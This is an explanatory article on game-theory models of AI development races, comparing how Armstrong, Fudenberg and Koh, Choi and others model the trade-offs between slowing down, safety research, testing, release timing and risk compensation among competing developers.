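# Slowing down and safety research as separate choices in models of AI races

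## How race models came to treat safety as lost speed

A race model of artificial intelligence (AI) is a game-theory model in which several developers (companies or states) gain from being first to build a very capable system, and all of them may suffer if the winner's system is unsafe. Researchers use these models to study how far competition pushes developers to cut precautions and what could restrain them.

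Many race models give each developer a single decision about safety and assume that a safer developer is always slower. Actual developers have several decisions to make. A company can hold back its next system, put more people and chips into making systems safe, test the systems it has, or guard them against theft. Each measure requires giving up something different, and rivals can see some measures far more easily than others. Researchers have not settled how many of the one-variable conclusions hold when these measures are modelled separately, and much of the newest work on the question consists of working papers with illustrative numbers.

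### Equilibria, and a race as a table of payoffs

Game theorists look for Nash equilibria, which are stable outcomes where no player would do better by changing only their own choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who like different coffee shops but would each rather sit together than alone in their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An equilibrium may be bad for every player, and when there are several, the concept alone does not determine which one the players will reach.

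*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lays out the reasoning of those who want their country to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. If neither of two rivals races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that order because they think racing is far more dangerous than its advocates acknowledge.

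The table does not include a decision about safety. Its payoffs already account for any danger from racing, so it cannot show how many precautions a developer would drop or what would make the developer keep them.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team decide how much safety to give up for speed. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

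A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which restates and extends the model, gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

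The score subtracts safety, so each unit of safety sets a team back by one unit in the race, for every team and at every level of safety. This loss matters less when the maximum capability μ is large, because teams then differ mostly in skill and gain little by skimping on safety. When μ is near zero, dropping precautions is almost the only way to get ahead. Bova and colleagues explain the subtraction on the grounds that meeting the technical standards that safety requires is costly and so slows a developer down.

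Suppose now that every team knows every other team's capability. (Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know less, and find that ignorance is safer.) Only the top two teams matter. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ, the leader's lead, and let *s* be the leader's safety. The trailing team starts Δ behind, so it can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning in that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to it, since that is about its chance of avoiding disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*: the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the trailing team values that success at 1 − *e*. It has no reason to overtake as long as

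*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's payoff from winning is *s*, so it chooses the highest *s* that the trailing team would not undercut. That level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity, because safety cannot go above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result, and Bova and colleagues print the same formula beside the payoffs. The formula describes the safest equilibrium. The payoffs also allow less safe ones, in which the trailing team picks a safety level so low that it would rather lose than win with it, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

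With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To overtake, the rival would have to choose a safety below 0.2, for a payoff of at most 0.2. Staying behind gives it 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.5, the rival would have overtaken, because it could have won with a safety just under 0.3, while losing would have been worth only 0.25. Halving the lead to 0.1 or doubling the enmity to 1 halves the leader's safety and raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

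Armstrong and colleagues also average the chance of disaster over all the capabilities teams might be randomly assigned. The leader's average margin among *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so when μ is smaller than the enmity *e*, the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). With μ at 0.4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance is 73 percent for two teams and 87 percent for five. The leader's margin tends to be smaller when there are more teams, and it gives up less of that margin for safety.

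In the model, widening the lead, lowering the enmity or merging teams reduces the risk of disaster. Bova and colleagues analyse one remedy, a Windfall Clause, under which firms pledge a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. A firm that knows it would share the prize has less to fear from losing. If each firm pledges half the prize to causes that it values at 80 percent of keeping the money, their formula lowers the effective enmity in the worked case from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader's safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls to 28 percent.

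A team in this model cannot do research that would let it reach a safety of 0.4 with a smaller loss of speed, though later extensions include this possibility. Disaster depends only on the winner's *s*, so the losers' precautions have no effect, even if a losing team publishes all of its safety work.

### SAFE, UNSAFE and the moratorium

Other, otherwise quite different models also trade safety for speed. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the sliding scale with two strategies. A SAFE player pays a cost *c* in every round and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE player skips the cost and moves at a speed *v* greater than 1 (*s* in the paper), but runs a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. Each round brings a small benefit, and finishing first brings a large prize, which tied players share.

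Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players in a population copy those who are doing better instead of calculating, and ask which strategy spreads. When the prize is close and large, the group as a whole is better off with everyone SAFE if *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, because a population of UNSAFE players collects prizes *v* times as fast but keeps only a fraction 1 − *p* of them. Copying, however, favours SAFE only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The 3 arises because an UNSAFE player wins the whole prize against a SAFE one and half against another UNSAFE one, while a SAFE player wins half against another SAFE one and nothing against an UNSAFE one.

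Han and colleagues call risks of disaster between 0.33 and 0.78 the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off SAFE but the population still moves toward UNSAFE. Below 0.33, they conclude that taking risks is best for the group too, and that regulation would do harm. The money cost *c* appears in neither threshold. When the prize is large enough, the only disadvantage of safety in this model is lost time, so a rule requiring safety can reduce welfare by delaying development.

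Roussel and colleagues update this scheme in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two states compete to build artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant domain. Each can declare a moratorium, which the model treats as a safety level of 1, or race at a safety level of 0.85. The lower level represents a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. "Safety acts as a tax on capability," they write, and the gap of 0.15 becomes a head start for the state that races. If two states are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible (an uncertainty parameter of 0.1), racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's probability of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

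Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let a catastrophe cost more than the prize is worth. With evenly matched states, the same uncertainty and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival under their formulas if it puts the cost of catastrophe above about 1.6 times the value of the prize. It will pause while the other races only if it puts that cost above about 8.9 times the value of the prize. Between these thresholds, each state pauses if it trusts the other to do so. This leads to their main claim that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest.

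The word "moratorium" suggests more than the model includes, though. Even when both states pause, one of them still wins and builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. The model leaves out both the length of the pause and any work done during it. It treats halting as the maximum level of safety, so a pause removes the danger by definition. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They list as a limitation that the model lacks a third option, in which a state puts more effort into safety while continuing to develop, but they expect this option would be rational only in a narrow range of circumstances.

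There are good reasons to represent safety and speed with a single variable. Careful testing and staged releases take time, and chips and researchers are scarce, so those used for safety cannot also be used for capability. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing altogether, base their case on the premise that racing means giving up some safety for advantage, citing Armstrong and colleagues.

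But they also present an opposing argument from advocates of racing, who say that research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their designers intend, depends on progress in AI itself. Results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and strong models could do some of the research. If that is right, a developer that slows down also gets less alignment research. Slowing down and improving safety would then conflict, at least in part, and a model that represents both with one variable cannot show how much.

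### Four levers

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (March 2025) separates safety progress from capability restraint. It describes every developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and Carlsmith names three "security factors" that help. Safety progress widens the range. Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range are and forecasts where the next step would put them. Capability restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range.

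His analogy is an expedition into a dark cave where some surfaces carry a toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, which represents safety progress, and a weak flashlight that shows some of it, which represents risk evaluation. They can also stand still, which represents restraint. If they only stand still, they are safe from the slime in front of them but get no further into the cave. A brighter flashlight would show them more of the slime but wouldn't remove it.

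Carlsmith's three factors describe what a whole civilisation can do, whereas a race model needs *levers*, which are things one developer can choose to do more or less of. There are four: restraint, safety research, evaluation and security. Restraint means developing more slowly or pausing. Delaying a release is a form of restraint that lets development continue. Safety research is work that makes present or later systems less dangerous, such as alignment or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Evaluation is testing how dangerous a system is. Security, which is not listed separately among Carlsmith's factors, means protecting models, code and findings from theft or leakage. Containment, which means keeping a developer's own AI systems from getting out, is a separate task, although the same engineers may do both.

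A developer that slows down loses ground in the race, and how much depends on its lead. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates "burning a lead", where a developer that is ahead slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", where it accepts that others will pass it. Even a developer that drops out, he points out, can go on producing safety research for everyone, and would probably have more resources for it. Safety research takes chips and people, but it need not slow capability research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among paying customers, capability research and safety research. Under one of the rules he studies, the extra computing power for safety comes out of the customers' share, so the laboratory becomes safer without slowing down, but its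 customers get less. Evaluation and security take staff time and add some friction to daily work, and evaluation slows development only if developers wait for the results.

Restraint, safety research, evaluation and security also affect risk differently. Restraint lowers risk while it lasts, whereas the results of safety research accumulate. Gan treats them as a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger of every later model, not only the one researchers were studying. Evaluation lowers risk only if someone acts on what it finds. Security affects who else will soon have a system, and so how much time the leader can take, but it doesn't make the system itself safer.

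Rivals cannot observe all forms of caution equally well, which matters once one developer's caution depends on another's. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under each rule he considers. For a full pause, the regulator must confirm that no computing power is training or improving models. If the laboratory keeps doing safety research during the pause, the regulator must also confirm that the computing power set aside for that research is really used for it, which requires judging the content of the work. A ceiling on danger requires an outside estimate of the danger itself. Security is also difficult to observe because good security hides things, including from those whom a developer might want to reassure.

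### Hazard, state hazard and step hazard

To compare what the levers do, a model needs a measure of danger over time. The Armstrong model has one disaster probability, which applies once, when the winner finishes. Gan uses a hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent (here e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity). The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

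Hazard comes from two sources. State hazard builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability. A deployed model, for example, has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. A state hazard of 0.01 a month adds 0.03 over three months and 0.12 over twelve. Step hazard comes with each gain in capability, from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. A step hazard of 0.05 is the same whether the developer takes three months over the advance or twelve.

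The distinction between state risks and step risks comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he applied it to more than AI. The danger of an asteroid strike is a state risk because it grows with every year of waiting. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the state risks humanity faces before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of building it, so he considered rapid progress in computer hardware mostly undesirable. Gan's state hazard covers only the danger from existing AI systems, which continues while their developers pause.

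In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment is the sum of the state hazard and the step hazard, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as safety knowledge grows. The step hazard is proportional to the speed of development. A developer that goes half as fast faces half the step hazard each month for twice as many months, so its total step hazard stays the same while its total state hazard rises.

In the Armstrong score, *c* − *s*, giving up speed always increases safety. In a model with hazards, it may not. Suppose two developers each face both of the invented hazards, a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.05 for an advance. The one that takes three months over the advance accumulates a total hazard of 0.08, which is a probability of catastrophe of about 7.7 percent. The one that takes twelve months accumulates 0.17, or about 15.6 percent. With nothing else changed, the slower developer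 faces about twice the risk. To be safer than the faster one, it would need enough safety knowledge to cut both hazards by more than half from the first month.

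## Slowing down while safety progresses by itself

The easiest way to study slowing down separately from other choices is to assume that safety improves at a fixed rate no developer can change, and that each developer decides only how fast to go. The only reason to slow down is then to give safety time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a working paper dated 24 September 2026. They start from a call that month by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for slower development at the frontier. They ask when firms that care only about their own profits would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

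### The threshold and the profits

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two units of time gains 2 units of capability. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can start again whenever it likes. The firm with more capability sets the frontier.

Safety is a threshold that rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1. It represents factors such as the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, and the firms cannot speed it up or slow it down. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that depends on the distance between the frontier and the threshold. The hazard may jump when the frontier crosses the threshold. It then stays level or rises with distance, and each further step adds no more than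 the one before. In the linear version, the hazard is a constant κ times the distance, so there is no jump.

This is a state hazard, so a firm that stops above the threshold stays in danger until safety catches up. If it stops 0.1 above the threshold and safety advances at 0.5, the danger lasts 0.2 units of time. The model has no step hazard, so racing is dangerous only because it carries the frontier further above the threshold.

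A firm's profit at any moment is e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, which is the only loss the firms consider. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also considered some of the harm to society.

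They compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always go at speed 1. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold both move at speed *g*, which keeps them on the threshold and out of danger. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm in front picks the best moment to stop and let its rival draw level. A pattern counts as an equilibrium only if neither firm has a better choice at any position the two could reach. The firms can see each other's capability and react only to current positions. Game theorists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium.

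### Where racing and pacing are equilibria

Profits in the model grow exponentially, which makes steady paths easy to value. For each unit of profit a firm earns now, a steady path is worth

1/(discount rate + hazard − growth rate of profit).

The discount rate *r* measures how much less a firm values later profits. When both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no hazard. When both race, their profits grow at α − β, but the hazard rises as they move further past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh replace this changing hazard with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. It is a weighted average of the hazards along the race, with more weight on earlier ones.

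The firms' behaviour depends on where the effective hazard lies relative to two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the extra profit growth from racing together instead of pacing together. The effective hazard is the extra danger. When it is below this cutoff, the extra growth is worth more than the extra danger, so both firms prefer racing together to pacing together.

That comparison is between joint choices, but it also determines what one firm would do alone. A firm that abandons pacing and races by itself sets the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race. Its profits are also at least as high, because its rival cannot go faster than speed 1. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race, whatever the other does, so below the lower cutoff no equilibrium keeps them pacing forever.

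The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race no matter what. Suppose this firm is ahead and at the threshold. If it slows to speed *g*, it avoids all danger for as long as it stays ahead. It gives up only its own extra growth, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress hurts it equally either way. If the effective hazard is above the cutoff, even a short slowdown is worthwhile, so it is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to always race.

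The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β. When both firms slow down, each avoids some of the harm that the other's progress would have caused it. A firm that slows down alone still faces all of that harm. Slowing down together can therefore benefit a firm at hazards where slowing down alone does not.

β works differently from enmity in the Armstrong model, where caring more about a rival's victory always makes disaster more likely. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, a larger β lowers the lower cutoff and does not change the upper one. Firms that harm each other more by advancing have more to gain from slowing down together, provided each can see what the other does and respond.

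Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. They choose κ, the slope of the hazard, so that the effective hazard is 0.9. The numbers are illustrative, and a unit of time does not correspond to any number of months. The table gives the value of each path per unit of current profit at this hazard and two others.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | One paces, the rival always races | Equilibria |
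|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

No row is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.3, both firms are better off racing, and the people who lose are those outside the firms whom a catastrophe would harm. At 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, and neither gains by breaking away from a rival that will respond by racing. Like the two friends choosing a coffee shop, each firm wants to do what the other does. Roussel and colleagues found a similar middle range in their moratorium model, where a state pauses if it trusts the other to pause.

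### A lone slowdown

Fudenberg and Koh show how much depends on the rival with an example in which the same slowdown can end in two ways. The effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower has a capability of 0.10. The leader slows to speed 0.5 while the follower races, so the gap closes after 0.2 units of time.

If the follower then slows down too, both firms move along the threshold from then on and face no danger. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, this is worth about 0.370 to the leader per unit of its initial profit. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again, having lost its lead and gained only a short period of safety. This is worth 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 the leader would get by racing from the start.

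A firm that expects its rival to race will not slow down, even though a failed slowdown loses only about 1.5 percent. A firm that expects its rival to stop will slow down, because 0.370 is well above 0.3448. The leader's opening move, the technology and the danger are the same in both cases.

Pacing can also fail because the firms start too late. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, and two firms are level with each other but already above it. If they wait for safety to catch up, their profits stay flat and the hazard continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the firms will wait if safety can reach them within about 0.12 units of time. If it would take longer, they race forever, even though they would have paced forever had they started at the threshold.

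Fudenberg and Koh also let firms base their choices on everything that has happened so far, so one firm can threaten to race forever if the other ever breaks away. Such threats do not move the lower cutoff, because each firm can still guarantee itself the value of racing. When the hazard is below that cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium that starts with the firms level on the threshold is a perpetual race. The discounting condition is demanding. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5, and in the worked example they do not.

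Memory can even make cooperation more dangerous, because firms that trust each other may use that trust to share the profits of a risky race. If firms are patient enough, and the hazard is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which one races while the other waits, and then they swap. Both earn more this way than by pacing, even though the racing takes the frontier above the threshold.

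### What faster safety progress does

Both cutoffs contain the factor 1 − *g*, so they fall as safety progresses faster. A firm that stays on the threshold already moves at speed *g*, so the faster safety advances, the less extra growth the firm can get by racing. Suppose again that the hazard is 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, with α = 2 and β = 1. Pacing is then an equilibrium if *g* is at least 0.1, and racing stops being one when *g* is above 0.55.

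Faster safety progress also has an opposite effect, because it can make racing less dangerous. A racing firm moves away from the safety threshold at speed 1 − *g*, so it stays closer to the threshold when *g* is high, which lowers the danger if the hazard rises with distance. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for the hazards they allow, this effect never outweighs the loss of extra growth. Faster safety progress therefore never shrinks the range in which pacing is an equilibrium, and it never widens the range in which racing is one. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does greater patience, because the greatest dangers come late in a race and impatient firms give them little weight.

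Under linear risk, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can. A racing firm then pulls away from the threshold so slowly that its hazard stays small for a long time. The extra growth from racing is also small, and the two shrink in proportion, so neither comes to dominate. In the example with α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3, their formulas make racing an equilibrium for slopes κ up to about 7.5 when *g* is 0.5, and this limit falls toward 4 as *g* approaches 1. With a slope of 3, racing is therefore an equilibrium at every safety speed from 0.5 upward. Pacing is an equilibrium there too, so faster safety progress does not determine which one the firms will choose.

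This result depends on the hazard being tiny just above the threshold. If crossing the threshold brings an immediate jump in danger, however small, racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* is close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Koh offer no evidence on which of these assumptions holds for AI systems.

### Holding back a release

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, capability earns profits and creates danger as soon as a firm has it. An actual company can hold back a finished system and keep developing the next, so it may move further ahead without its rivals seeing anything. (Fudenberg and Koh find that such hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, and their companion paper *Racing to Ruin* studies how quickly rivals observe each other.)

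*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models only the release decision. Two firms each have a finished system that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each firm can either release its system or test it. A firm with a safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, and the firm then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system.

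Testing never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it can miss an unsafe one. If a system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, and the test catches 80 percent of unsafe systems, a pass lowers that chance to about 20 percent. Firms that enter the market together share it equally, but a firm that released a safe system in the first period keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters in the second. The two systems' risks may be correlated because firms use similar methods to build them.

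Suppose first that tests are perfect, so a firm that waits one period learns whether its system is safe. Each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, a catastrophe costs the firm as much as one period's monopoly profit, and both periods count equally. A firm that releases an untested system alone then earns an average of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 times the monopoly profit in the first period. The two firms together would do best to test.

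Early release also brings a larger share of the later market, however. This matters only if both systems turn out to be safe, which happens with a probability of about 33 percent if the correlation is 0.5. Three cases follow from Choi and colleagues' formulas:

- If the first firm keeps 90 percent of the market, early release gains it 0.33 × 0.4, or about 0.13. That is more than the loss of 0.10, so each firm releases without testing whatever the other does.
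- If it keeps 70 percent, the gain is about 0.065. A firm will not release early alone. It will do so if its rival does, because the two then split the first-period loss and each bears only 0.05.
- If it keeps 60 percent, the gain is about 0.03, and both firms wait and test.

With a 70 percent share there are two equilibria, one in which both test and one in which neither does. Choi and colleagues attribute the second to fear of missing out. They also find that when tests are perfect, a higher correlation makes early release more likely, because both systems are then more likely to be safe and compete later, and an early start is valuable when they do.

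Imperfect tests can have the opposite effect. If the two systems are very similar, a firm may learn more about its own system from a rival's release than from its own tests. Each firm then wants the other to go first. Sometimes only one releases early, and sometimes neither does, although their joint profits would be higher if both did. When liability equals one period's profit and both periods count equally, premature release is the typical problem if systems are a little more likely to be unsafe than safe. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms instead hold back more than would maximize their joint profit. Above about 73 percent, they would not release early even if they acted together.

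Choi and colleagues call the reluctance to go first "insufficient entry", but entry is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' profits. They also show that society does best when neither firm releases early, provided a catastrophe would do enough harm to society and the two periods count about equally. In that case, waiting for a rival to take the risk is closer to what is best for society, even though the firms wait for selfish reasons.

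Making firms pay for harm only partly solves the problem. Choi and colleagues derive the liability that aligns a single firm's release decision with society's interest. Measured in multiples of the firm's profit, this liability is the total harm divided by the sum of one and the benefit to consumers. If a catastrophe would cost 50 times the profit and consumers gain 4 times the profit, the firm should be liable for 10 times its profit. Two competing firms can still release too early under the right liability, because each also wants the larger market share.

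Delaying a release may be a better option in this model than in practice, because in the model an unreleased system does no harm and the firm uses the wait to run tests and acts on the results. Real companies use systems internally before release, and delaying release does not remove the danger from that use. Choi and colleagues leave out spending on making systems safer, which they name as a natural extension.

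*International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to deploy a technology that endangers both. It examines how the states' relative knowledge, their enmity and the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance affect their willingness to cut corners. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so a state that waits can learn more before it deploys. Its rival is also learning, so a leader that waits may be overtaken. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, a follower that draws level stops racing, and the leader knows it.

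### Whether delay adds danger

In all these models, slowing down gives safety time to improve. Critics of delay point out that waiting has its own dangers, some unrelated to AI. An AI that remained under control might help prevent engineered pandemics, so each year without it would prolong the exposure to them. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives researchers more time to solve the alignment problem but also extends the period in which other technologies, such as synthetic biology, could cause a catastrophe. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the others combined.

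Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that all other existential risks add up to 0.2 percent a year, building superintelligence today would carry a 10 percent risk, and safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining AI risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers the AI risk by about half a percentage point and adds less than 0.2 points from other sources, so the total risk falls. Waiting keeps lowering the total risk for about 19 years, until the AI risk is just under 4 percent. If research removed less than 1.8 percent of the remaining AI risk each year, even the first year of waiting would increase the total risk, and building superintelligence immediately would be safer.

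*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the state risks of waiting from the transition risk (also called step risk) of deployment. Its writer was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. According to the post, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. The writer calls any such estimate very speculative. The result depends on how fast the risk from AI falls during the wait, which nobody has measured well.

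Nick Bostrom makes a different case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people alive now, who will all die eventually unless medicine improves dramatically. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest calculation, launching it raises average life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is about 97 percent. That calculation leaves out how the gains are distributed and the possibility that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. His more complicated models account for these factors and still often favour accepting a high risk.

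The danger of delay here is that people will die of ordinary causes in the meantime, so the argument does not show that waiting makes a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom says he planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk but set the question aside. People who also care about future generations have a reason to wait longer than his models suggest, because those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe but much less from a delay.

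Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Competition makes this plan difficult to carry out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that have raced far beyond the safety threshold face a long and dangerous wait, and they may prefer to keep racing. In Choi and colleagues' model, the prospect of a larger market share can lead firms to skip the final testing. A developer with no close rivals could follow Bostrom's plan, but two evenly matched developers might both reach AGI quickly and then fail to pause.

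Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) extend the case for speed to technology in general. They argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that concern for humanity's long-term survival should usually favour faster progress. Some technologies increase existential risk, but others, such as vaccines, reduce it, and a richer society is willing to pay more for safety. If danger depends only on the current level of technology (a state hazard), a society that progresses faster accumulates less of it.

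Fudenberg and Koh also use a state hazard, a term they credit to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, but speed has the opposite effect in their model. Their hazard depends on how far capability is ahead of safety, and safety advances on its own schedule, so going faster widens the gap instead of shortening the time spent in danger. The case for speed works if faster growth also brings more safety, which a planner can arrange by spending part of the new wealth on safety. Two firms that compete for profits and cannot buy safety have no way to do this.

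The case for restraint has a matching weakness, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold keeps rising at the same rate when the firms pause. Advocates of racing dispute this, arguing that alignment research needs stronger models to work on. If they are right, the rate, *g*, falls during a pause. Halving *g* doubles the time that a firm paused above the threshold stays in danger. If safety work stopped along with development, *g* would be zero and the firm would stay in danger for as long as it waited. With a hazard of 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, and α and β as before, pacing stops being an equilibrium once *g* is below 0.1. A model with restraint alone cannot determine how many months of delay a given amount of research is worth, because that depends on how delay and research affect each other.

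## Safety research when rivals respond by speeding up

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at a rate that nobody can change. In practice, a developer, a government or a charity can speed up safety progress by paying for more researchers and computers. A safety discovery makes any given AI system less dangerous. It may also change which systems developers build and how soon, because danger is one of their reasons for holding back.

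Economists use the term *risk compensation* for taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. The effect of safety research therefore depends on how much of the added safety developers trade for speed or power.

### One developer without rivals

Risk compensation can occur without competition. Suppose a single developer is choosing how powerful a system to build. In this invented example, a system of power *C* is worth *C* to the developer if it is safe, and nothing if it causes a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is *C*/*S*, where *S* is the existing stock of safety research. The developer's expected gain is *C*(1 − *C*/*S*), which is highest when *C* is half of *S*. With 10 units of research, the developer builds a system of power 5 and accepts a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. With 20 units, it builds a system of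 power 10, and its expected gain doubles while the risk stays at 50 percent.

Now suppose the developer also has an existing business worth 2, which a catastrophe would destroy. It then maximises (*C* + 2)(1 − *C*/*S*). With 10 units of research it chooses a power of 4, for a risk of 40 percent. With 20 units it chooses a power of 9, for a risk of 45 percent, so the extra research makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer has less reason to protect its existing business when research makes much larger gains possible.

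The outcome is better if a system's power has a limit. If that limit is 6, the developer without a business can only raise its system's power from 5 to 6 when safety research doubles, and the risk falls from 50 to 30 percent.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied the same problem for competing developers in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned their model into a web app, explains the model with a curve showing the highest performance available at each level of safety. A company can move along the curve by accepting more risk in return for more performance.

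A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. Risk would fall if companies kept performance the same, but each company can now offer more performance at the old level of risk, and it expects its rivals to do so. Modeling Cooperation describes a case where researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every company and government about it. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because competition has led companies to trade the whole improvement for more performance.

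Companies do not respond to safety research by speeding up when they have already reached what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are likely to be there already. They cannot turn a safety breakthrough into much more performance, so it makes their systems safer. Moderately careful companies have stopped short of the boundary and still have room to speed up. In the web app, making alignment gradually cheaper raises total safety only once alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary.

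Safety research may therefore help most where companies are least careful. If companies are already somewhat careful, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help. Making companies more careful could reduce how much safety research adds, though careful companies may still be safer overall.

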